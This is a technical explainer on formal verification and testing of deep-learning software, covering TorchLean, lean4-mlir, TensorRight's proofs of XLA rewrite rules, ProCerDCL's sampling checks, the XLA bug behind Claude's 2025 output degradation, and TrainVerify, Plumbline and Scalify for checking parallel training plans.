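TorchLean makes a tensor's shape part of its type, which prevents a common mistake. A PyTorch program might subtract four target values, stored as a plain list, from four predictions, stored as a table with four rows and one column. PyTorch stretches both to fit and returns a 4 × 4 table of the differences between every prediction and every target. Averaging the squares of these differences gives a plausible but wrong loss. In TorchLean, Lean rejects the program before it runs unless the programmer explicitly asks for the stretching.

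Tools that analyse neural networks usually work on an exported copy of the model. The copy can differ from the original, for instance in how it pads the edges of an image, in which case a proof about the copy may not apply to the program that runs. TorchLean uses one computation graph to execute the model, differentiate it and verify its properties. Each operation has a single mathematical definition that works with several kinds of number. With real numbers, the graph for (3x)² gives 36 at x = 2. With intervals, a single evaluation shows that every x between 1 and 2 gives a result between 9 and 36.

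George and colleagues proved the general theorem about the backward pass for these graphs over the real numbers. It applies to any graph whose operations have proved rules, and the project has since added more rules. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the current guide to the code, the operators that take a fixed number of inputs have 166 numerical inputs in total, and the gradient for each has a proof. Some proofs exclude certain points, such as division by zero. Separate theorems record which value the library returns for ReLU at 0 and similar cases. An automatic check fails if a gradient lacks its proof or has only an empty theorem such as "the backward pass equals the backward pass".

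In the May 2026 version of the paper, the proofs covered attention without a mask but not the masked version, which stops a model from using later words. They also did not cover a complete GPT-style model, or loops and branches whose path depends on the data. The proof that TorchLean correctly translates a program into its graph applied only to a restricted part of the language.

### Defining 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean

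Lean's built-in 32-bit floating-point numbers are fast, but it is hard to prove anything about them because the proof checker has no access to how they work. George and colleagues therefore defined 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean, including infinities, the two zeros (+0 and −0) and the special value for undefined results. They proved that each basic operation gives the exact real result, correctly rounded, whenever the result is finite.

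With such a definition, a proof can address errors that do not occur over the real numbers. Networks often compute log(eᵃ + eᵇ). If a is 100 and b is 0, the answer is almost exactly 100, but e¹⁰⁰ is too big for a 32-bit floating-point number, so a direct calculation gives infinity. Programs usually avoid this by factoring out the larger exponential and computing 100 + log(1 + e⁻¹⁰⁰), which is equal over the reals but does not overflow.

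The project has since moved its arithmetic to the FloatLib library, which supports other precisions and can automatically prove bounds on rounding error for many operations. The project still assumes that a particular chip follows the definition. TorchLean's *BugZoo* describes how the code states this assumption explicitly, so any theorem that depends on it must list it.

### What the demonstrations proved

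The demonstrations concern the behaviour of small trained networks. In one, a Lean program checked a handwritten-digit classifier on 360 test images of 8 × 8 pixels. The classifier labelled 349 correctly. For 318 of them, the program confirmed that changing every pixel value by up to 0.02 could not change the answer.

A second test used 30 standard problems about a larger digit-recognition network. TorchLean's simplest method solved none of them, and its better methods solved six. An outside program running on an Nvidia GPU found bounds that would solve 13, but George and colleagues count such a result only after the Lean checker has confirmed it.

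A confirmed result can still be weaker than a theorem. According to TorchLean's guide, a successful run shows only that the checker accepted the evidence. The result is guaranteed only if someone has also proved that whatever the checker accepts is true. A full Lean proof also requires Lean's proof checker to verify that the first checker accepted the evidence.

The third demonstration shows how much the precise arithmetic slows computation. It involved a neural controller and a second function meant to show that the controlled system stays stable. One stage searches for points where the stability conditions fail and adjusts the networks. For a small version of this stage, ordinary Python code took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds with its bit-by-bit arithmetic, some 80,000 times as long. TorchLean also proved that the loss stayed below about 0.187 over a small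 region, but this bound does not establish stability because the search treats positive losses as possible failures.

### What TorchLean hands to outside code

For longer training runs, TorchLean gives most of the arithmetic to other software. How much of the computation the proofs describe depends on how the user runs the model:

| How the user runs the model | What computes the values | What computes the gradients |
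|---|---|---|
| In Lean, on a CPU with FloatLib arithmetic | TorchLean's operators | TorchLean's backward pass and rules |
| In Lean, on a CPU with built-in 32-bit numbers | TorchLean's operators, using arithmetic that the proof checker cannot see | The same backward pass and rules, with that arithmetic |
| In Lean, on a GPU | LibTorch, the C++ part of PyTorch | TorchLean's backward pass, using LibTorch's result for each operation |
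| In Python, through TorchLean's wrapper | PyTorch or JAX | PyTorch or JAX |

The first option comes closest to the proofs, though it still relies on Lean's compiler, some C code and the processor. On a GPU, TorchLean combines the local gradients correctly but takes each one from LibTorch. If LibTorch returned 6 instead of 12 for the squaring step in the first example, TorchLean would multiply 6 by 3 and return 18. Lean can check the shapes of the tensors passed to such a call, but TorchLean's *External Tools and FFI* states that Lean does not inspect the compiled code being called.

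The Python wrapper gives the weakest guarantees. It captures the graph of an existing PyTorch or JAX model and checks the graph's structure and types. PyTorch or JAX then runs the model and computes the gradients. TorchLean's guide warns that these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. They also do not prove that PyTorch's gradient rules are correct. TorchLean's *Proof Systems Beyond Bounds* points out that if someone adds an operation to PyTorch with the wrong backward rule, PyTorch may execute the rule exactly as written and still return the wrong gradient.

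### lean4-mlir, from a proved gradient to a GPU

Brett Koonce's lean4-mlir generates a complete training step, including the gradients and the weight update, from a network described in Lean. It prints this step in StableHLO, a text format for tensor programs, and a compiler turns the text into GPU code. No Python or automatic differentiation runs during training. Koonce wrote the software to accompany a book, *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*. An appendix, "On Verification", divides its claims into those it proves, those that hold by construction and those it only tests.

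The proofs show that each layer's backward pass matches the derivative of its forward pass over the real numbers. They extend to whole networks, including the image models ResNet-34 and ViT-Tiny, and depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones in Lean. An earlier edition, described in *Axioms at a glance* in Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4, had 48 theorems with no unfinished proofs, but also 30 axioms. About 11 of these assumed that layers such as convolution and attention had correct backward passes.

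Other theorems connect the derivatives to the generated program. Lean represents the program as structured data, in which the backward pass of a simple layer is a single item that multiplies the incoming gradient by the weight matrix W. One function maps this item to its mathematical meaning, which Koonce proved equal to the layer's derivative. Another function, the printer, turns the same item into a line of StableHLO.

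The printer generates the text directly from the proved data. Nobody copies formulas by hand, so later code changes cannot make the program and the proof disagree. But the printer has not been proved correct. If it printed an instruction that used the columns of W instead of the rows, the theorem would still be true, but the GPU would compute the wrong gradient. If W were square, the shapes would still match, so a shape check would miss the error.

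ReLU has no derivative at 0, and Lean's mathematics library defines the derivative of a function as 0 wherever none exists. lean4-mlir defines the reference backward pass for ReLU as this derivative, so the theorem that the two agree is true by definition and does not verify the generated program. The useful theorem compares the derivative with the generated instruction and requires every input to be nonzero. Without this condition the two can differ. For the inputs 0 and 5, for example, the library's derivative is 0 for the whole pair, but the generated program correctly passes the gradient through for the 5.

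### What lean4-mlir only tests

The printer, the compiler and the floating-point arithmetic all depend on tests. The simplest kind nudges an input and measures the change. For f(x) = (3x)², this gives

(f(2.001) − f(1.999)) / 0.002 = 36,

which matches the backward pass. The project has 25 such checks on its gradient formulas. It also trains the same networks in JAX, a learning library from Google, and compares the results. For a small digit network, the losses after the first step differed by about 0.0000002.

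JAX normally uses the compiler XLA, and so does lean4-mlir for its main training runs, so a bug in XLA could affect both sides of a comparison. To avoid this, the project runs the tests with a second compiler, IREE, on the Lean side, as Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4's *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* explains.

For the smallest networks, Koonce also proved bounds on the rounding error, assuming that each operation rounds within the standard limits. In a three-layer digit network, the theorem allows an error of up to 5,100 in the scores that decide between digits, while the largest measured error was 0.000016. The bound is too loose to prove that rounding leaves the chosen digit unchanged. The measurements are more reassuring because rounding never moved a ReLU input to the wrong side of zero in 29.5 million cases, but they come from one training run.

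The TorchLean project reports that its networks train about as well as ordinary ones. Its ResNet-34 reached 74.14 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and all seven of the book's ImageNet comparisons were within 0.2 percentage points of the JAX version. The runs took weeks on four consumer graphics cards, whereas Certigrad had trained a small model on two processor cores.

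### What separates these libraries from PyTorch

Certigrad and lean4-mlir both show that proofs do not make these libraries slow. But the libraries get their speed from Eigen, XLA or LibTorch, which have no comparable proofs. When TorchLean does the arithmetic with its own definitions, even a tiny task can take 20 minutes. A fast library with every layer proved correct would also need verified compilers and GPU kernels.

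PyTorch also has far more operations. When its developers announced version 2.0, they counted more than 2,000 and planned to express them through about 250 simpler ones. That would also reduce the number of gradient proofs needed, because an operation built from proved parts doesn't need a separate one. But many of PyTorch's operations have separate code for different chips and number formats, and a proof over the real numbers doesn't cover those differences.

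Both newer projects have also changed quickly. In the May paper, TorchLean used the GPU through its own wrappers and kernels and Nvidia's libraries, but it now uses LibTorch. lean4-mlir has replaced IREE with XLA as its main compiler. Neither change invalidated the gradient theorems, because they concern the mathematical definitions and not the code that runs them. For the same reason, the proofs still pass when the outside code changes, even if the change introduces a bug. TorchLean's GPU version, for example, works with PyTorch 2.13 or later, so a new bug in one of PyTorch's gradient rules could reach TorchLean users.

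## XLA and proofs that a machine-learning compiler's rewrites are correct

In late August 2025, a fault in XLA, the compiler that JAX and lean4-mlir rely on, began to degrade some of Claude's text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists it as the last of three overlapping infrastructure bugs, after a routing error and a misconfiguration.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software considers only the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a total probability that is typically 0.99 or 0.999. Finding them requires sorting the probabilities. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, the sorting is spread across many chips.

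In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose it. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but by default XLA may run some operations in 32 bits to save time. In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.301, which bfloat16 rounds to about 0.3008. If one step computes the highest probability in 32 bits as 0.301, and the next step keeps only tokens that reach that value, the top token's 16-bit probability falls just short and the token is dropped.

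The company's August update fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second fault. The software used an approximate operation to find the top tokens quickly, and this operation may make mistakes among the unlikely tokens. The compiled operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of inputs the chip processes together) and model configurations. Engineers reversed the update for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, after about ten days. They reversed it for Opus 3 on 12 September, when user reports suggested the same bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. They then switched to an exact operation, which was no longer much slower.

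Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried new versions on small groups first. These tests missed the bug partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The same prompt could also fail once and work the next time, because the bug depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the two other bugs made the complaints harder to interpret.

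### Why compilers rewrite graphs

XLA receives a model as a computation graph and replaces parts of the graph with more efficient ones that should give the same result. Programmers can easily introduce wasteful steps when they combine library functions. For example, one function might add zeros around a tensor and the next might cut them off. Each step may copy the whole tensor, so removing both saves time. Some rewrites also prepare the graph for later improvements, such as merging several operations into one.

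XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 rewrite rules, according to *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It runs whenever XLA compiles a program, so a wrong rule could affect many models. When the paper appeared, nobody had verified the rules. XLA's developers relied on unit tests and sometimes restricted a rule to simple cases because they weren't sure it was correct in others.

Most rewrites are correct only under some condition. Take the input [5, 6] and add a zero at each end:

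[5, 6] → [0, 5, 6, 0]

Slicing positions 1 and 2, counting from 0, returns [5, 6], so the compiler can delete both steps. Slicing positions 0 and 1 returns [0, 5], so deleting the steps would change the result.

Suppose the input X has n numbers and the program puts l zeros in front of it. Position j of the padded list contains X[j − l] if j is at least l and less than l + n, and 0 otherwise. If the slice starts at s and takes n numbers in a row, its entry i is the padded list's entry s + i. When s = l, this is X[l + i − l], or X[i]. The rewrite therefore requires that the slice start where the padding ends, take exactly n numbers and skip none.

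A unit test can easily miss a missing condition. With the input [0, 0], the wrong slice also returns [0, 0].

### How TensorRight states a rule

TensorRight is a tool for proving such rules. The user writes the original expression, the replacement and the condition in a small language whose operations closely follow XLA's. In the example, the original expression is a slice of a padded tensor X and the replacement is X.

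The proof must cover tensors of every size, so TensorRight represents X as an unknown function from positions to numbers and its length n as an unknown whole number. An SMT solver can reason about such a function without listing its values, using only the fact that the same position always gives the same number. For the padding rule, TensorRight uses the solver to search for values of n, l, i and X that satisfy the condition but make the two sides differ at position i. No such values exist, so the rule is correct for lists of any length. If the user forgot to require s = l, the solver could return l = 1, s = 0, i = 0 and X[0] = 5, where the original gives 0 and the replacement gives 5.

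The number of dimensions also varies. A list has one, a table has two, and a batch of colour images usually has four. TensorRight's language groups the dimensions that a rule treats alike, so a user can write a single rule for padding any number of dimensions. However, each query to the solver must fix the number of dimensions, and there are infinitely many possible numbers to check.

### Why a few dimensions are enough

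Checking a rule only on lists can miss errors, because an invalid rule may still hold in one dimension. Arora and colleagues give an example. In each dimension, the original expression keeps the first half of a tensor, while the replacement keeps every second element. Both then set to zero every position whose indices are all at least 1.

For the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the original keeps [1, 2] and the replacement keeps [1, 3]. After the last step, both are [1, 0]. For a 4 × 4 table containing the numbers 1 to 16 in order, the results differ:

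original: [1, 2], [5, 6] → [1, 2], [5, 0]

replacement: [1, 3], [9, 11] → [1, 3], [9, 0]

Only the bottom-right number has both indices at least 1, so the others survive and reveal the difference.

Checking this rule in two dimensions is enough, because any counterexample in more dimensions can be reduced to a two-dimensional one. Suppose the rule's two sides differ at position (0, 0, 1) of a three-dimensional tensor. Dropping the first dimension leaves position (0, 1) of a two-dimensional tensor, where they still differ. The choice of dimension matters, because dropping the third would leave (0, 0), where the two sides always agree.

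In the general argument, each entry of a rule's output depends on a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the position lies outside the padding. Each condition is true only if it is true in every dimension, so a true condition stays true whichever dimension is dropped. A false condition fails in at least one dimension and stays false as long as that dimension is kept. Preserving a condition's value therefore requires keeping at most one particular dimension.

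A rule may also read the same tensor at several positions that hold different numbers. Dropping a dimension must not merge two of these positions, so each pair may require one more dimension to stay. For a rule with m conditions that reads a tensor at n positions, the number of dimensions to check is at most

k = m + n(n − 1)/2,

or 1 if the formula gives 0. In the example, there is one condition, and the two sides read the tensor at two different positions, so k = 1 + 1 = 2. Any counterexample with more than k dimensions can lose one and remain a counterexample. If none exists with k dimensions or fewer, the rule holds for every number of dimensions.

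TensorRight computes this limit for each group of dimensions and checks every combination up to the limits. In practice this takes little work because 110 of the 115 rules it proved needed only one case.

### What the solver does

For each case, TensorRight works out both sides of the rule at an unspecified position and passes the resulting formulas to a solver, usually Z3. The solver has to show that both sides have the same size, that the replacement never reads outside a tensor, and that the values are equal. Verification took less than a second for 108 of the rules and about 23 seconds for the slowest.

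Sums are harder because a matrix multiplication of unknown size adds an unknown number of products. TensorRight leaves each sum unexpanded and checks whether both sides of the rule add the same terms. The user supplies a pairing of the terms, and the solver checks that it matches each term on one side with exactly one equal term on the other. This worked for 13 of 17 rules with sums. For the other four, either the solver could not confirm the pairing or none existed, and Arora and colleagues leave the rest of the argument to the user. They call TensorRight a push-button system, which is fair for most rules but not for these.

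### Which XLA rules it proved

Arora and colleagues tried all 175 rules in the simplifier. TensorRight could express 121 of them and proved 115:

| Kind of rule | In XLA | Expressed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Functions such as exponentials and powers | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums and other reductions, including matrix multiplication | 22 | 20 | 17 |
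| Rules that depend on the order of elements in memory | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Others, such as padding and slicing | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

Two earlier automatic tools did much less. TASO, which derives rewrites from a list of basic axioms, could express 14 of the rules and prove six. PET, which relies on statistical tests, could express 18 and prove 16. These results applied only to tensors of particular sizes, and 61 of the XLA rules have conditions, which neither tool supports. The comparison favours TensorRight somewhat, because its developers designed its language around XLA's operations. Other researchers had already used Rocq to prove rewrites for tensors of any shape, but they had to write the proofs by hand.

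The largest group of rules that TensorRight cannot verify uses operations such as reshape, which keeps the elements in order but arranges them in a new shape. Counting from 0, the element in row 1, column 0 of a 2 × 6 table has six elements before it, so reshaping the table to 3 × 4 moves it to row 1, column 2. An element's new row depends on both its old row and its old column, but the argument for dropping dimensions requires each dimension to act separately. The Rocq proofs can handle reshapes. TensorRight also lacks some operations that read or write scattered positions, and the solvers have little support for logarithms and powers.

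Of the six rules that TensorRight could express but not prove, three timed out, mainly because solvers are slow at division and remainders. The other three needed facts about sums that the tool did not have.

TensorRight can also help developers extend a rule. XLA can merge padding into a convolution, an operation that slides a small table of weights across an image, but it doesn't do so in the more complicated cases. A comment in its source code says of one such case that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". That case is difficult because a convolution can itself insert zeros between neighbouring inputs. If a program pads [5, 6] to [0, 5, 6] and the convolution then puts one zero between neighbours, the result is [0, 0, 5, 0, 6]. To get the same result from [5, 6] directly, the convolution needs two zeros in front instead of one. Arora and colleagues worked out the general formula that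 removes this restriction and proved it correct with TensorRight.

### What a proved rule leaves open

XLA runs rewrite rules written in C++, but TensorRight verifies the researchers' restatement of those rules in its own language. If the C++ code checked only the slice's length and not its starting position, XLA would turn [0, 5] into [5, 6], even though the rule in TensorRight had a valid proof. Closing this gap would require a proof about the C++ code, or a generator that produces the code from the proved rule.

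TensorRight's proofs also use real numbers, so they ignore rounding. After the simplifier, XLA still has to merge operations and generate instructions for a particular chip. Unlike CompCert's proofs, TensorRight's stop before those stages.

TensorRight would probably not have caught either fault in Claude's token selection. Its proofs treat values as real numbers, so switching an operation from 16 to 32 bits changes nothing in them and the precision mismatch could not appear. Anthropic describes that switch as expected behaviour of an XLA setting, so it was arguably not a compiler bug.

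The approximate operation is harder to judge because Anthropic does not identify which part of XLA was wrong. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggests an error specific to TPUs, perhaps in a later stage. A rewrite with a missing condition could also explain why the surrounding operations mattered. But TensorRight has no operation for finding the largest entries, so someone would first have to add and specify one. The specification could not require an approximate operation to return the k largest entries, because it is allowed to miss some. But this failure would have violated a weaker requirement that the result always include the largest entry.

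### ProCerDCL and a guarantee from sampling

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the compiler as a black box and measures how often its output goes wrong. It runs a model before and after compilation on the same random inputs and compares the predicted labels. Rounding, C++ code and later compiler stages all affect the compiled model, so the comparison can reveal errors from any of them.

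Ordinary testing does this too, but passing the tests may mean little. If the two versions disagree on 1 per cent of inputs, 100 random tests will still find no disagreement about 37 per cent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. ProCerDCL keeps sampling until it can give one of two answers about the true rate of disagreement p:

YES: p ≤ θ

NO: p > θ + η

The user chooses the tolerated rate θ, the margin η and a small number δ, such as 1 per cent. The probabilities of a wrong YES and of a wrong NO are each at most δ. If the tool reaches a fixed limit on samples before the evidence supports either answer, it returns NONE.

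With θ at one in 1,000 and δ at 1 per cent, a single test planned in advance would need about 4,600 agreements in a row. ProCerDCL needs stronger evidence because it checks repeatedly whether it can stop, and each check adds a chance of stopping wrongly by luck. Its tests at this threshold used a median of 13,312 inputs, each run through both versions of the model.

Li and colleagues used ProCerDCL to test PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, and Nvidia's TensorRT on image classifiers. Each check covered small random changes to one image. Of 840 checks, 817 returned YES, 19 NONE and four NO. They also changed one layer's weights by 20 per cent during compilation. This altered only one of 1,000 ordinary test predictions, but ProCerDCL returned NO for 16 of 30 images. A 2 per cent change altered none of the test predictions, and ProCerDCL never returned NO, because the rate of disagreement stayed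 below the threshold.

They then tested ProCerDCL on two real bugs in software that converts PyTorch models for TensorRT. In one, the converter replaced smooth interpolation between pixels with the value of the nearest pixel. ProCerDCL rejected the faulty version for all 30 images and accepted the repaired one for all 30. The other bug affected a vision model's attention layers. ProCerDCL rejected the faulty version for 21 images, reached no verdict for six and accepted it for three. The bug did not affect inputs close to those three images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests would have exposed both bugs, so these cases do not show that the tool finds more bugs than testing does.

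A TensorRight proof covers every input, but only for an idealised rule. A YES from ProCerDCL applies to the actual compiled program, but it allows rare failures and covers only the distribution the inputs came from. It also relies on the program always giving the same answer for the same input, whatever ran before or alongside it. Li and colleagues checked this by repeating and rearranging batches, and no prediction changed. But when they ran inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256, four of 25,088 predictions changed for one small model compiled with TensorRT, so each verdict holds only for the batch size tested.

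These limits matter for the fault that affected Claude, which appeared only at certain batch sizes and could affect one run of a prompt but not another. A check at the right batch size, with the surrounding operations in place, might have found it. Because Claude picks tokens at random, two correct runs can differ, so the tool would have needed a different comparison, such as whether the most probable token was still available.

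A threshold suitable for an image classifier may also be too loose for a language model. Suppose a fault makes one token in 10,000 wrong. A check with a threshold of one in 1,000 should accept the fault, but if the errors are independent, nearly 10 per cent of 1,000-token replies would contain a wrong token. Li and colleagues report that checks with thresholds near one in 10,000 still need millions of model runs.

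## TrainVerify and Scalify, which check models split across many chips

A compiler such as XLA rewrites a model's graph to make it faster. Training a large model also requires software that divides the graph among thousands of chips and adds the communication between them. According to the slides for *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025), training Llama 3 took up to 16,000 GPUs, about three months and roughly $100 million. An error in how the software divides the work can waste much of that time and money without stopping the run.

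Developers commonly divide the work in three ways. In data parallelism, each chip has a copy of the model and processes different training examples. The chips then average their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. Tensor parallelism divides a single operation, for instance by giving each chip some of the rows of a weight matrix. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips and passes small batches through them in turn. Large runs combine these methods. One plan for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, uses 64 copies of the model, each with 16 pipeline stages of eight GPUs, for a total of 8,192 GPUs.

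### Errors that do not stop training

Suppose two chips share the multiplication of the row [1 2] by the column [3 4]. The answer is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Chip A holds the 1 and the 3 and gets 3, while chip B holds the 2 and the 4 and gets 8. The chips then need an all-reduce, an operation that adds the numbers held by a group of chips and gives every chip the total. If a programmer leaves it out, chip A passes 3 to the next layer and chip B passes 8. The program doesn't crash, because the next layer takes a single number as input and each chip still supplies one.

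Adding up the results twice is also wrong. If both chips already hold 11, a second all-reduce gives each of them 22. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mistake in software for training DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Eight chips shared each layer, and one set of weights received a gradient eight times too large.

Splitting tokens across chips can also produce the wrong average loss. Suppose chip A has three tokens with losses of 1, 2 and 3, and chip B has one token with a loss of 10. The mean loss is 16/4 = 4. But if each chip first computes its own mean, the results are 2 and 10, which average to 6. The gradient is then wrong because chip B's token counts three times as much as each of the others. Lu and colleagues report that developers and users of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, needed months of discussion to locate a loss-scaling bug.

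They also searched the change logs and bug reports of three training systems for errors specific to parallel training, and found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. About two-thirds involved dividing an operation or its data incorrectly, and most of the rest were communication errors.

### What loss curves can miss

Developers often test a new way of splitting a model by comparing loss curves from the new and old methods. Wang, Purandare and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoParallel* for a tool from Meta that automatically chooses how to split a PyTorch model. They trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for 1,000 steps on 32 GPUs, once with the tool's plan and once with a plan written by experts. Over the last 100 steps, the two losses differed by 0.80 per cent on average.

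Some difference is normal, because the two plans add numbers in different orders and the rounding errors build up during training. To find out how much, Wang and colleagues ran the experts' plan again with the same GPUs arranged differently, and the loss changed by 0.82 per cent. AutoParallel's result is within this usual variation, but a bug that moved the loss by half a per cent would be too. The comparison could also miss a bug that affects both plans, such as one in DTensor, the PyTorch component they both use to divide tensors.

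The loss curve is only a secondary check for AutoParallel. Wang and colleagues argue that AutoParallel's plans are correct by construction because they combine DTensor's rules for splitting each operation, and each rule preserves the result except for the order of additions. They take those rules from PyTorch without proving them.

Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, gives some idea of how much such tests miss. It compares each part of a training run with a reference that does not come from the code under test. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued without an error while the loss fell. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed Plumbline's whole-run checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably. Only one of the 32 silent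 problems was first detected by these checks.

In one case, the software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of a weight matrix swapped in each of its 32 experts (parts of the network that each process some of the tokens). The matrices were square, so the swap did not change their shapes. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell and the run passed. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed the error, but a newly released model may have no earlier run to compare with.

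Plumbline's more sensitive check runs a single training step and compares the gradient g with the gradient g_ref from a separate implementation:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖.

If g is eight times too large, s is 7. A step fails the check when s is more than four times the normal variation from rounding and repeated runs. In a review of past results, steps without known faults reached at most 3.44 times that variation, while faulty steps that failed reached at least 4.35 times. The limit only narrowly separated the two groups, and a smaller error could pass. Wen and colleagues also run the check only on selected inputs and settings, using the first few layers of each model.

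### TrainVerify's comparison with a single device

TrainVerify instead tries to prove that a parallel plan is right for every input. Its formal specification is the single-device version of the model, which developers usually write anyway. No real chip could hold the largest models, but the proof does not require anyone to run them. If f is the single-device version and g is the parallel one, the goal is to prove that

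g(x) = f(x) for every x.

The parallel version comes from nnScaler, which produces an execution plan listing what each chip computes and sends during one training step. The plan includes the backward pass and the weight updates, so the check also covers errors in gradients.

TrainVerify replaces the numbers in both versions with symbols. If the two chips multiply the row [a b] by the column [c d], the results are:

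single device: ac + bd

chip A before the all-reduce: ac

chip B before the all-reduce: bd

both chips after the all-reduce: ac + bd

The SMT solver Z3 then searches for values that make a chip's final result differ from the single-device result. None exist when the all-reduce is present, but if it is missing, Z3 could return a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4, for which chip A has 3 instead of 11. The symbols stand for real numbers, so rounding cannot hide the error or cause a false alarm.

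For each tensor in the original model, TrainVerify needs a record of how the pieces on different chips fit together. They may be copies, parts to join end to end, or partial results to add. nnScaler has this information while it divides the model but normally discards it, so Lu and colleagues modified nnScaler to keep it.

The formula for a model with 126 layers would be far too long for the solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs correspond and tries to prove that the outputs do too. If every stage passes, the outputs of the whole model also correspond. TrainVerify can check several stages at once, because the proof of one stage doesn't have to wait for the proofs of earlier ones. The whole plan fails verification if any stage does.

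### Why a smaller tensor is enough

A single stage can still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors before calling the solver. This works because most operations in a language model compute every output with the same formula, using inputs whose positions follow a regular pattern. For example, output i might use input i or input 2i + 3.

Two patterns of this kind that agree at i = 0 and i = 1 agree everywhere, just as two points determine a straight line. Suppose the single-device version reads input 2i and a faulty parallel version reads input i. Both read input 0 when i is 0, but when i is 1, the single-device version reads input 2 and the parallel version reads input 1. Checking a tensor with only two outputs therefore exposes the mistake. With several dimensions, checking the positions where every index is 0 or 1 is enough.

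Sums need a separate argument. A sum repeats one operation, addition. If two versions agree for every pair of numbers, they must be applying the same operation, so they also agree for longer lists. A sum of 4,096 products split between two chips could therefore shrink to four products, two on each chip. With only one product per chip, neither chip would do any addition of its own, and the check could miss an error in that step.

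The argument would not cover code that treated position 1,000 differently from the rest, because that breaks the regular pattern. Some common operations, such as picking the largest entries of a list, also need separate treatment. Lu and colleagues sketch the proof in their conference paper and refer readers to their preprint for the full proof.

### The plans and bugs that TrainVerify checked

Lu and colleagues verified plans for three sizes of Llama 3 and three of DeepSeek-V3. The smallest plan took about 12 minutes to check. The Llama 3 plan for 8,192 GPUs took 8 hours, and a 2,048-GPU plan for the largest DeepSeek-V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, took 9 hours. All the checks ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. Nine hours is short compared with a two-month training run, but a developer who changes the plan has to run the check again.

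TrainVerify was tested on 14 past bugs from the three training systems, recreated in nnScaler. It rejected all 14 faulty plans, each within a minute. The bugs were chosen from the categories that TrainVerify is meant to cover, so the result does not show what share of all training bugs it would find.

TrainVerify also exposed three new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, which its developers confirmed. The most serious kind gave chips the wrong position numbers, which mark the order of the tokens. If two chips share a text of six tokens, chip A should use positions 0, 1 and 2, and chip B 3, 4 and 5. Some plans gave both chips 0, 1 and 2, so the second half of the text looked like the start of a new one. The cause was a wrong annotation about how nnScaler could divide the operation. AutoParallel depends on similar information in DTensor's rules. The other two kinds of fault had not yet changed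 any results.

Some training plans differ from the original model on purpose. For example, to reduce communication, DeepSeek-V3 limits which machines can process a token. Users can tell TrainVerify to replace such an approximation with the exact computation before it compares the graphs. The proof then shows that the rest of the plan is correct but does not measure the effect of the approximation.

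### Scalify's rewriting of both graphs

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called Scalify. Developers sometimes compare two graphs by hand, rewriting them step by step until they look the same. Scalify automates this with an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions when a rule shows they are equal. For example, the rule 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b puts both sides in one group. The e-graph keeps both forms, so a rewrite never removes an expression that a later rule might need. If the outputs of the single-device graph and the parallel graph end up in the same group, Scalify has shown that the graphs are equivalent.

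Other rules track how the chips have divided each tensor. When two chips each multiply their own part of [a b] and [c d], a rule labels the results as partial sums. Another rule relabels partial sums as complete copies after an all-reduce. If the all-reduce is missing, the label stays "partial" and the outputs never match. Scalify detects this without writing out ac + bd, which makes it much faster than a solver. It also analyses a layer once and reuses the result for layers with the same structure.

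A bug in Amazon's Transformers NeuronX, which runs language models on Amazon's own AI chips, shows why the rules must follow the order of the data as well as its shape. The software had to rearrange results for several texts. In a simplified version with two texts of three tokens each, the results arrive in the order

a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3.

The faulty code cut this list into two rows of three:

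[a1, b1, a2]

[b2, a3, b3]

The correct code makes three rows of two and then swaps rows and columns, which gives [a1, a2, a3] and [b1, b2, b3]. Both versions produce two rows of three, but the faulty one mixes the two texts.

Zulkifli and colleagues tested Scalify on five models, using a computer with six processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Each model took between 48 seconds and about three minutes to check.

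| Model | TrainVerify, one training step | Scalify, inference only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.2 hours (512 GPUs) | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 2.4 hours (512 GPUs) | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8.0 hours (8,192 GPUs) | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 9.0 hours (2,048 GPUs) | not tested |
| Mixtral 8x7B | not tested | 1 minute 52 seconds |
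| Mixtral 8x22B | not tested | 3 minutes 1 second |

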